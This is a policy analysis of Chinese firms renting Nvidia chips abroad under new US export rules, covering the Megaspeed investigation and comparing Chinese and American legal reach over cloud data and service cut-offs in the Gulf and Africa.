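The developer sends its training data over the network or on hard drives and starts the run. The software regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters, so a breakdown erases hours of work instead of weeks. When training ends, the developer downloads the last copy. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can send to China in about 13 minutes.

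From then on, the developer can run the model at home on Huawei's chips and no longer needs the chips in Malaysia. If the US government later cuts off the rental, it can stop the developer from training another model on those chips, but the developer keeps the one it has already trained.

Chinese companies may also rent chips abroad to run models for customers there. Only the profits then need to go back to China, and customers in Jakarta or Dubai, for example, get answers faster when the chips are nearby.

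### How much computing power they rent

Rented compute is harder to count than exported chips because a rental leaves no customs record. In August 2026, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The deals with known chip counts give a minimum for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent's 15,000 B200s and INF Tech's 2,300 chips, if those were also B200s, provide about as much computing power as 39,000 H100s. That total leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which probably rent more than INF Tech does.

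Contract values suggest a much larger figure. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the research firm of the same name has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. At Tencent's $80,000 per chip, that would pay for 157,000 B200s, or about 360,000 H100s. This is only a rough estimate, since contracts differ in length and some of the lost business may come from non-Chinese customers.

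| Computing power | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Rentals by Tencent and INF Tech | 39,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger campus, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, at Tencent's price | about 360,000 |
| Huawei's whole output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, on SemiAnalysis's estimate | 1.1 to 1.7 million |

The table mixes chips in use, chips on order and a year's production, so its proportions are only rough. The rentals equal between 4% and 41% of Huawei's output for 2026. They probably matter more than that share suggests, because Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in South-East Asia, according to Tan.

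The last row covers smuggling, which people often confuse with renting. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The table gives a range because an H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, while a chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks needs about 2 kilowatts but does more work.

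Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. If a Taiwanese server goes through Malaysia to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues conclude that the public statistics alone show about $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

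The gap in the statistics is good evidence that expensive servers reach China through other countries, but weaker evidence of how many of those shipments were illegal. Readers cannot tell from an average price which chips the servers contain, and BIS has considered licences for H200-class sales to China since January. SemiAnalysis also sells the database behind its 1.5-gigawatt figure, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. But if it is even half right, smuggling has given Chinese developers more computing power than renting has, and limits on renting will not stop the smuggling.

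### What is documented in Asia, the Gulf and Africa

Malaysia is the centre of the rental business. Large data centres from Johor to Senawang have become an important source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh adds that the US government largely chose this system by knowingly leaving the rentals legal.

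On 12 November 2026, just before the rule came in, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were seeking more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected tighter American limits (carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller developers were considering South-East Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). All of this comes from three unnamed people. Companies gained little from any large contract signed that week, because the rule also covers existing services after 90 days.

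In January 2026, news reports said Chinese companies were seeking access to Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, in the Gulf. The reports are plausible, since the Gulf was about to receive some of Nvidia's best chips and Chinese companies could not import them. But a search for chips is much weaker evidence than a contract with a customer, a price and a number of chips, like Tencent's in Japan. The companies would also now need a licence for any rental big enough to train a large model. At the speeds Nvidia has announced, a single rack of 72 Rubin chips would come close to the licensing threshold or cross it.

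There is no comparable case in Africa of a named Chinese company renting a known number of Nvidia chips. Small rentals could easily escape notice, but large ones have hardly been possible because few African data centres have had enough chips. Cassava planned to start with about 3,000 in South Africa, a fifth of what Tencent rented in one deal. Huawei's data centres in Kenya and Senegal aren't evidence of such rentals either, since no AI chips are known to be there.

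### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips for training AI models. It was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). Investigators have been asking whether it helped Chinese companies get chips that American rules should have kept from them.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips, which was generally legal at the time. The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed sent the chips themselves to China, which would have been illegal without a licence.

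The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Singaporean authorities questioned Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and withheld her passport. They suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role at the company but found insufficient evidence of a crime. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

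The Megaspeed case became a political scandal in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case and was running a criminal investigation. The two departments later confirmed that Justice was leading it.

Jensen Huang had resigned by 12 November. A few days later, Nvidia's chair said the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 22 November President Trump called for his return, and the board reinstated him the next day. Nvidia said that senior US officials had given their views and that his return posed no risk to national security.

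Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but he wanted Nvidia to continue investigating its own compliance with export rules (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The resignation therefore did less lasting damage to Nvidia's influence in Washington than seemed likely at first. Nvidia did change how it supervises exports. Independent directors now sit on a committee for national security and export controls, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

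On the day of Huang's return, BIS filed a rule that put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They need a licence for anything that American export rules cover, and applications face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diverting chips. The rule does not say that any of them has diverted chips.

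| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed rents out computing power on Nvidia chips | Established |
| It rented that power to Chinese companies | Suspected; generally legal before 19 November 2026 |
| It sent restricted chips to China | Alleged; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Alleged; newspapers attribute the view to American authorities |
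| Jensen Huang broke export law | Trump says the government has no evidence of this; Nvidia's inquiry continues |
| BIS considers Megaspeed a serious diversion risk | Established, and the reason for the blacklisting |

Megaspeed may be only part of the problem. Leong mentions a $7.5 billion gap in the accounting for the chips, which suggests that other intermediaries are involved.

### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

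On 26 November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told customers with existing orders about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt would last or end once the companies worked out how to follow the new rules.

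The halt largely follows from the law, because most buyers in these countries now need a licence for AI chips. Servers already on their way on 19 November may still be delivered until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. But a Malaysian hospital or university with no Chinese customers must also wait.

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have responded by putting loans for related projects on hold, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. A five-year contract is poor security for a loan if it can become illegal after 90 days.

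Nvidia had already tried a milder limit of its own. In early November it was reportedly requiring cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their use for non-Chinese customers (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Under such a quota, a data centre with 10,000 B200s could still have rented Chinese companies 4,900 of them, which have almost 15 times the computing power the November rule allows without a licence.

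### What a data-centre operator can find out

An operator has to find out who its customer is and, to use the exemption for recommender systems, what the customer is doing, both of which are harder than they sound.

An operator can ask for company documents, check who pays the bills and search sanctions lists. This takes minutes when the customer is Alibaba, but much longer when it is a new company in Singapore whose shareholders are companies in other countries. Tan lists the main difficulties: shell companies can hide the real owner, a private network connection can hide where users are, and a customer can spread its work over several providers. Even a careful operator cannot detect the last of these, because it cannot see what the same customer rents elsewhere.

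Large training runs are harder to hide. They need thousands of chips in one place for weeks or months, and few start-ups can pay for that without well-known investors. An operator that asks where the money comes from will catch some customers whose registration papers look fine.

It is easier to guess what customers are running on rented chips than to prove it. Training usually keeps many chips busy day and night and causes heavy traffic between them, whereas demand for a finished model rises and falls with its users. The operator can measure electricity use and network traffic without reading any data, but these measurements would not reliably distinguish training a language model from training a large recommender system. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, though they are technically able to.

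Many supporters of export controls want the law to require operators to check their customers. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* describes one such proposal by Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at the think tank CNAS. The November rule comes close to requiring these checks for large rentals, because an operator that deliberately avoids asking may still be treated as knowing the answer. Operators will probably ask more questions as a result, but they have a motive to accept a convenient answer from a customer that rents half the data center.

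### What BIS can inspect

BIS can ask another country's government to let its officers visit a data centre, and it seems to have done this at Megaspeed well before the scandal. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June American and Singaporean officials checked the site and interviewed Alice Huang, according to the news-summary site AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months later, and the criminal investigation is still open.

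If that is typical, inspections are too slow to stop a three-month training run. They are also better suited to detecting smuggling than illegal rentals. An inspector can discover missing servers by counting them, but finding an illegal rental would require contracts, payment records and logs of who used the machines, as well as tracing the customer's owners.

BIS has a few hundred employees to enforce controls on every kind of sensitive good, including AI chips. According to Tan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that checks on hardware exports already strain BIS. Tan suggests that BIS start with customers on the Entity List, require audits above a set amount of compute, and examine licence applications only for clusters big enough to train the largest models. BIS has adopted a threshold low enough to cover much smaller clusters,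 so it may have more applications to review than Tan had in mind.

Suppliers and banks may do more than inspectors to enforce the rule. Nvidia, Dell and the banks acted within about two weeks of it, before any known BIS penalty for breaking it. A data centre operator can mislead an inspector for a while, but it cannot expand without new chips and loans. This pressure works best on operators that want to grow, and does little to stop one that already has its chips and is willing to lose its supplier.

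### Objections from industry and lawyers

A week before BIS published such limits, SemiAnalysis argued against them in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). It repeated the familiar arguments that the US government can watch Chinese developers who rent American chips and cut them off almost at once. It added that the profits go to American companies, and that American start-ups benefit from the research and free models these developers publish.

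The point about profits is sound, and the $12.58 billion of business disrupted in two weeks supports it, if that figure is right. The November rule also supports the claim that the government can cut off access, although existing customers got 90 days. The claim that the government can watch is weaker. If Chinese developers choose Malaysia partly to avoid American surveillance, the US government sees less there than it would in Virginia. Patel and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the question, since they sell research to investors in the AI industry. They do not oppose all controls, and prefer limits like those in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule.

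Other objections are that the operator pays for the checks and loses customers, and that its government loses investment while another country's officials decide whom the operator may serve. Tan expected complaints from South-East Asia for this reason and warned that some operators might turn to Chinese chips. Few could do that soon, because Huawei is short of chips for its own market.

Lawyers have questioned the rule's legal basis and its effect on existing contracts. BIS counts a new use of the chips as a transfer, but an operator could argue that it has transferred nothing because it still owns the chips and runs them in the same room. Morrison Foerster's doubts about BIS's claims on earlier rentals suggest that this argument has some force. It would be difficult to bring before a court, though, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review.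 Most companies will probably object in the comments due by 19 January 2027 or apply for a licence.

The rule is harder to defend because it doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data centre there and use it from abroad. A Malaysian operator can fairly ask why a Chinese customer is considered a threat in Malaysia but not in the United States.

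### Will the business move to the Gulf and Africa?

Chinese companies are unlikely to move large training jobs to the Middle East or Africa, at least legally. A company that needs a licence to rent chips in Malaysia would also need one in Kenya or Saudi Arabia, because the same limit on renting applies in all three countries.

The Gulf has the electricity and will have the chips, but its biggest operators, G42 and Humain, would risk the most by renting to Chinese companies. They depend on American approval for each new generation of chips, BIS already monitors them, and they have large American customers to fill their data centres. A big Chinese rental would make sense for them only with a licence. BIS decides these cases individually and could grant one, but no such decision is publicly known.

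In most of Africa, an ordinary company can import AI chips without a licence, so BIS may not learn in advance who will use them. This could attract customers who want to avoid scrutiny, but a cluster big enough for serious training would be one of the largest on the continent, and Nvidia and the lenders would notice it. The Commerce Secretary could also add the host country to the licence list, as happened to Malaysia.

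Smaller rentals are more likely to grow. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That would suit ByteDance and Tencent in Riyadh, or Alibaba in Dubai. They have little chance of getting a licence to buy Nvidia chips for their own data centres, but each can rent up to 757 H100s from a local operator without a licence. That is enough to offer a chatbot to Gulf businesses. African operators could sell the same service on a smaller scale if they have spare chips and reliable power.

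A Chinese company that still wants thousands of American chips for training can legally rent them in the United States instead. Whether many will do so depends on how much they fear American surveillance and whether they expect Congress to ban that as well.

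## Who can reach the data and who can cut the service

Chinese developers hesitate to rent chips in Virginia partly because American agencies could watch them. A hospital in Cairo can have the same worry about Chinese agencies if it uses Huawei Cloud. The Chinese and American governments can both press their companies to hand over data held abroad. There is stronger public evidence that the United States has spied through its suppliers than that China has, and the best-documented service cut-offs involve American companies.

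### Four separate questions

Sellers of "sovereign" clouds stress that the data stays in the country. That settles only the first of these questions:

- Where is the data? The answer decides whose police can walk in and seize the disks.
- Whose law binds the operator? A company has to obey the country it works in, and often its parent company's country as well.
- Who holds the keys? A stolen file is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it.
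- Who can stop the service? The owner of the building, the cloud provider and the supplier of software updates may all be able to, and so may any government that can give them orders.

Who can reach the data and who can cut the service differ between data centres that news reports all call Chinese. The row on keys assumes the usual arrangements, because the contracts are not public.

| | Huawei's Cairo region | Kenya's data centre at Konza | Alibaba's Saudi venture | An American region in Saudi Arabia |
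|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data is | Egypt | Kenya | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |
| Whose law binds the operator | Egypt's, and China's through the parent | Kenya's | Saudi Arabia's | Saudi Arabia's, and America's through the parent |
| Who holds the keys | Huawei, unless the customer does | The Kenyan agency or its customers | The venture, unless the customer does | The provider, unless the customer does |
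| Who can stop the service | Egypt, Huawei, possibly Beijing | Kenya; Huawei could stop its support | Saudi Arabia and STC; Alibaba could stop its support | Saudi Arabia, the provider, Washington |

### Chinese law and data held abroad

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to "provide support and assistance to and cooperate with the State intelligence work". The translation is from *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling. The law also lets intelligence officers require such help and inspect files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution.

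Article 7 has no geographical limit. Mannheimer Swartling sees three ways the law could reach a subsidiary abroad:

1. China could claim that the law covers the whole corporate group.
2. Chinese citizens on the subsidiary's staff remain bound by it wherever they live.
3. An agency could ask the parent company in China to give the subsidiary orders or replace its managers.

The last is the most practical because it requires no disputed claim to jurisdiction in Egypt. An official would only have to talk to Huawei in Shenzhen. This would work much less well on Alibaba's Saudi venture, because Alibaba owns 10% of the shares and cannot direct the board. The firm that analyzed the statute relied on an English translation and on international law, and it states that it offers no opinion on how Chinese courts would read the statute.

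Huawei has relied on an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law does not let the government order companies to plant back doors in their products. The law also sets some formal limits. Article 7 of the intelligence law requires help "according to the law", and article 35 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires security agencies to complete "strict approval formalities" before they obtain data. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* suggested that this procedure might narrow the intelligence law. But the state itself grants the approval, and no Chinese company is publicly known to have fought an intelligence request in court. The maximum fine for a company that refuses a request under article 35 is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which Huawei could easily pay. Huawei would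 worry far more about losing the goodwill of the government, which is also its customer and lender.

Article 36 of the same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan in serious cases. It does not give China the power to collect data overseas. The article does not cover a file stored in Cairo, but if Huawei copies that file to Shenzhen, an Egyptian prosecutor needs Beijing's consent to obtain the copy.

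New rules on outbound investment, in force since July 2026, add a similar obstacle. According to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), organisations in China that face a foreign investigation must comply with Chinese secrecy, data and export law before they provide evidence. A Kenyan regulator investigating a leak could therefore wait a long time for maintenance logs that Huawei keeps in China.

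China's Data Security Law applies to data handling abroad that harms China's security, the public interest or the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law allows China to freeze the assets of foreigners who endanger its cybersecurity. Neither provision is aimed at ordinary Egyptian records.

China's rules on sending data out of the country mostly protect information about people in China. A company that sends the sensitive data of 10,000 or more people abroad in a year normally has to pass a government security assessment. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024) exempts personal data that comes from abroad, is processed in China and leaves again, provided the processing adds no Chinese personal data or "important data". An Egyptian hospital could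 get 50,000 patient files back from a Chinese AI service without that assessment. But China's security agencies could demand the files under article 35 while they were in the country.

Software flaws could give the Chinese government a less visible way to reach data. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws they discover to the authorities and keep them from the public and from foreigners until officials have assessed them. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warns that this may give the government time to exploit a flaw before others learn of it. The warning applies equally to Konza and Cairo, because a Kenyan operator using Huawei's software has the same flaws to patch.

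These laws do not require a subsidiary in Riyadh to send its customers' data to China, but they do not clearly stop the Chinese government from asking for it. China promised not to do so in a March 2021 initiative with the Arab League, under which states "shall not obtain data located in other States through companies" without permission, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). The initiative is a political statement that no court or inspector enforces. China's worldwide version, reproduced in Cyber Policy Portal's *Global Initiative on Data Security*, also includes a line that states should not make their companies bring data obtained overseas home for storage. The Arab League text omits that line, and the ministry did not explain why.

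### American law and data held abroad

American law is more explicit about its reach. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Microsoft fought it and won on appeal in 2016. The case had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the Act ended the dispute. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored in another country.

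To read the contents of an account, investigators generally need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a specific crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) says the act does not permit bulk collection. The department adds that the more than 60 members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must have the same kind of power. Members now include Nigeria and Senegal.

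Chinese companies can also fall under the act if they do enough business in the United States, and courts decide case by case how much is enough. If an order conflicts with Egyptian or Saudi law, an American judge weighs both countries' interests, and the provider may have to break one law or the other. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

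US intelligence agencies have used a separate law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to obtain foreigners' communications from American providers. A court approves the procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets. The US government counted about 268,000 targets in 2023. The safeguards that the Justice Department describes for criminal cases therefore do little to reassure an Egyptian ministry worried about espionage.

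The United States also tries to keep Americans' data from China. President Biden issued an executive order on this in 2024, and the Justice Department's rule took effect in April 2025. The rule forbids American companies to sell bulk sensitive data to buyers in China and five other "countries of concern", or to companies at least 50% owned by owners in those countries. Cloud contracts with such companies are legal only under strict security requirements. For health records, "bulk" means data on more than 10,000 Americans within a year.

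Huawei's Riyadh subsidiary falls under the rule. Alibaba's Saudi venture probably doesn't, because its Chinese owners appear to hold well under half of it. Alibaba engineers with access from Hangzhou would still be covered. The rule protects information about Americans, so it doesn't apply to a Saudi hospital's records on Saudi patients.

### What host governments require

The Saudi and Emirati personal data laws both allow transfers abroad under certain conditions, although El Kadi describes them as requiring data to be stored in the country. The strict requirements come mostly from rules for particular kinds of data.

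| Country | What must stay | What may leave, and on what test | Rules for providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | More sensitive classes of government data; banks need the central bank's approval to host data abroad | Personal data, with adequate protection or approved safeguards and no harm to national security | Registration with the regulator, by class of data |
| UAE | Health data, with exceptions set by ministers; bank customers' data | Other personal data, to countries with adequate protection or under a contract or consent | Separate laws in the Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial zones |
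| Egypt | No general duty for personal data | Personal data, if protection abroad is at least equal and the data protection centre grants a licence | Licence for operating a data centre |
| Kenya | At least a working copy of data from identity registers, elections, public finance, schools and basic health care | Other personal data, with proof of safeguards; sensitive data also needs consent | Registration of larger data handlers |
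| Nigeria | Government data | Personal data, with adequate protection, consent or another legal ground | Registration of data handlers "of major importance" |
| South Africa | Government data bearing on national security | Personal data, with adequate protection, consent or contractual need | Prior approval for sending sensitive data to countries with weak protection |

These rules set the same tests for providers of every nationality, although a licensing official may well treat a Chinese company differently from an American one.

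Enforcement of data protection laws varies more than their wording. Egypt passed its law in 2020 but issued the detailed regulations only in November 2025, and gave companies a year to comply. In Kenya, by contrast, the High Court suspended the sharing of medical data under a health-aid agreement with the United States in December 2025, after a consumer group objected.

Storing data in the country also makes it easier for the host government to read. El Kadi's examples of state spying include Saudi Arabia's reported use of Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, against activists and journalists, and the UAE's reported use of the messaging app ToTok. The local police may well be a greater danger to a dissident in Riyadh than a foreign intelligence service.

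### Data embassies

A data embassy stores one country's data in another country, with legal protection like that of a diplomatic mission. Estonia created the first in Luxembourg after a 2017 agreement, so that its land register and other essential records could survive an attack at home. Luxembourg's police may not enter the server room without Estonian consent. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers keep data there under their own countries' law.

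Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further by creating three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run its own data centre under a treaty. In an extended hub, a company would run a data centre under a foreign country's law. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would serve foreign customers whose content stayed under the law of a designated country, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that country's court orders. The regulator took comments until May 2025 and does not seem to have published a final version since.

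Such an agreement binds only the host government. If Kenya kept a copy of its population register with an American provider in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia would have promised not to access the data, but the US CLOUD Act would still apply to the provider. If the provider were Huawei, Saudi Arabia's promise would not bind the Chinese government. Estonia avoids much of this problem by keeping control of its own machines and keys.

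### One patient file in Cairo

Suppose a private hospital in Cairo stores a patient's file in Huawei's Cairo region.

The file is stored in Egypt, where the law treats it as sensitive. The hospital normally needs the patient's written consent and a licence to process it. Egyptian authorities can demand it from the hospital or from Huawei's local company. China's article 36 does not apply, but a Chinese intelligence agency could ask Huawei in Shenzhen to have its Egyptian subsidiary fetch the file. The subsidiary's staff would break Egyptian law if they obeyed.

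If the hospital's database fails and an engineer in Shenzhen logs in to fix it, the hospital may need a transfer licence, even if the engineer only looks at the file on a screen. This is because Egypt's definition of a cross-border transfer includes displaying and retrieving data. If the engineer saves a copy, China's articles 35 and 36 apply to it.

The hospital asks an AI model on Huawei's overseas Ascend service to summarise the file. If the chips are in China, the whole file goes there, which again requires an Egyptian licence. The summary can come back without a Chinese security assessment. The contract determines whether Huawei must then delete the copy in China, and the hospital has no good way to check that it has.

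If the hospital used an American cloud in Dubai instead, the file would leave Egypt on the first day and need a licence. Emirati authorities could then demand the file, and so could American prosecutors with a warrant. Huawei's Cairo region has a legal advantage here, but the hospital loses that advantage if it lets Huawei do repairs or AI processing in China.

### The African Union headquarters

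A government may never use the legal power it has over a company, and spying does not require legal power. Critics of Chinese suppliers most often cite the case of the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese company built. It opened in January 2012.

In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union (AU) headquarters had sent data to servers in Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years. According to its unnamed sources, AU technicians noticed the traffic in January 2017. The organisation then replaced its servers, turned down a Chinese offer to configure the new ones and found microphones in desks and walls.

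China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who headed the AU Commission, said the allegations were false. Huawei, which had supplied much of the computer equipment, said any leak had not come from its technology. The AU signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019.

The claim about nightly traffic is specific, and several people at the AU seem to have confirmed it to journalists. But nobody has published the network logs or a technical report. The denials are also weak evidence, because the AU had diplomatic reasons to avoid a quarrel with China. It is plausible that data went to Shanghai, but there is no public proof that Huawei took part.

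Several later cases have better evidence for some part of the story:

- In 2020 Reuters obtained an internal AU memo which described how suspected Chinese hackers had copied footage from the headquarters' security cameras. Japanese researchers had alerted the organisation. China denied involvement.
- In 2023 Reuters reported that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenyan ministries, partly to learn about Kenya's debts to China. They got in by tricking an employee into opening an infected file. China's embassy denied it.
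- In 2021 Bloomberg reported that an update to Huawei equipment at an Australian phone company in 2012 had contained code that copied traffic, sent it to China and then deleted itself. Former officials blamed Chinese agents among the technicians. Huawei rejected the account.
- In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped the Ugandan and Zambian governments spy on political opponents. The newspaper found no sign that Beijing was behind it. Huawei and both governments denied the report.

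The Kenyan hackers did not need a Chinese supplier and might have broken into an American system the same way. The Australian case is the most direct support for the fear about remote maintenance, but it relies largely on unnamed officials from governments that had already turned against Huawei. No one has publicly documented the Chinese state taking a customer's data through a Chinese cloud region in the Middle East or Africa. This is somewhat reassuring, but good espionage leaves little evidence and these regions are only a few years old. The worry is most serious for systems like the one Huawei proposed in Egypt, which would have served the military and searched the population database. *US-China AI Rivalry Escalates in Egypt* (2026) lists access to that data among Washington's fears.

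### The same test for American suppliers

The record on American agencies is clearer, mostly because of leaks. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, showed that the National Security Agency collected foreigners' communications from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other companies. The US government confirmed the programme's existence and defended it as lawful.

In 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and had weakened the machines to read customers' messages. The customers included Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and South Africa. The reporters worked from the CIA's own internal history, which is far stronger evidence than exists in the AU headquarters case.

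A government in the region that fears foreign espionage therefore has documented reasons to distrust American suppliers. The American and Chinese legal systems still differ in a way that matters to companies and private citizens. Microsoft could take its own government to court over emails stored in Ireland, publicly and with some success. The difference matters less to a defence ministry, which both countries would regard as a legitimate intelligence target.

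### Cutting off the service

When the US Treasury puts a person or organisation on its sanctions list, American companies generally have to stop serving them. Foreign sanctions and a company's own rules can have the same effect.

| Customer | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe's users in Venezuela, 2019 | Adobe announced that it would close their accounts, then kept them open under an American licence | US sanctions |
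| Karim Khan, prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Lost his Microsoft email account | US sanctions on him personally |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, 2025 | Microsoft suspended its services for about a week | European Union sanctions |
| An Israeli military intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services | Microsoft's rules against mass surveillance of civilians |

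Microsoft says it never stopped serving the International Criminal Court as a whole. The case still alarmed officials in many countries, because a decision in Washington had affected an email account at a court in The Hague. Nayara's experience is closer to what an African company might face. Nayara had broken no Indian law, and it went to court in Delhi to get its data and services back.

No Chinese cloud provider is publicly known to have cut off a government in the region for political reasons, but Chinese vendors have the technical means to do so. In November 2024, solar inverters in the United States stopped working after a remote command from China, apparently because of a commercial dispute over who was allowed to sell them.

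The July 2026 regulations also give Beijing new legal powers over Chinese investors' control of companies and assets abroad. According to Charltons, if an investment endangers China's national security, officials can order the investor to end it and dispose of the assets by a deadline. They can also review a sale, so Egypt might need Beijing's approval to take over Huawei's Cairo cloud region even if Huawei agreed.

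Article 13 of China's outbound investment regulation bars investors from transferring technology that China bans from export, and requires permission to transfer restricted technology. It affects maintenance because the ban includes sending technicians, giving "cross-border technical guidance" and arranging training, according to the translation in China Briefing's *What China’s New ODI Regulation Mean for Multinationals* (2026). Replacing a failed disk in Cairo is very unlikely to count. Helping with an advanced AI system could count if China put that technology on its control list, and Huawei's engineers would then have to stop or apply for permission.

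Other Chinese rules push providers to keep serving customers. Regulations of April 2026 let China act against companies that carry out foreign sanctions it considers improper. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* advises companies to consider the regulations before they suspend services or maintenance. The commerce ministry has since issued its first order against complying with certain US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. A government that expects American sanctions could reasonably see a Chinese cloud as the safer choice, unless it also expects a quarrel with Beijing.

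### What customer-held keys prevent

A cloud usually encrypts each file with a data key and then encrypts that data key with a master key. Whoever controls the master key can read the file. There are three common arrangements:

1. The provider creates and keeps the master key. A court or spy agency that can compel the provider can get the file.
2. The customer creates the key but stores it in the provider's key service. This gives the customer a record of each use and a way to revoke the key, but the provider's software still handles it.
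3. The customer keeps the master key in its own hardware outside the cloud. The provider can then hand over only scrambled data.

The third arrangement protects an archive well but data in use much less, because a processor normally has to work on readable data. When the Cairo hospital asks a model to summarise a patient's file, the hospital's system releases the key. While the model runs, the readable text sits in the server's memory, where a dishonest operator could copy it.

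Some newer chips, including Nvidia's H100, can block the operator from reading their memory and prove to the customer which software is running. The H100 also encrypts the data that passes between it and the server's main processor. These protections help a ministry that trusts Nvidia but not the company running its servers. Because the customer still has to trust the chip's maker, they help less when Huawei makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centre.

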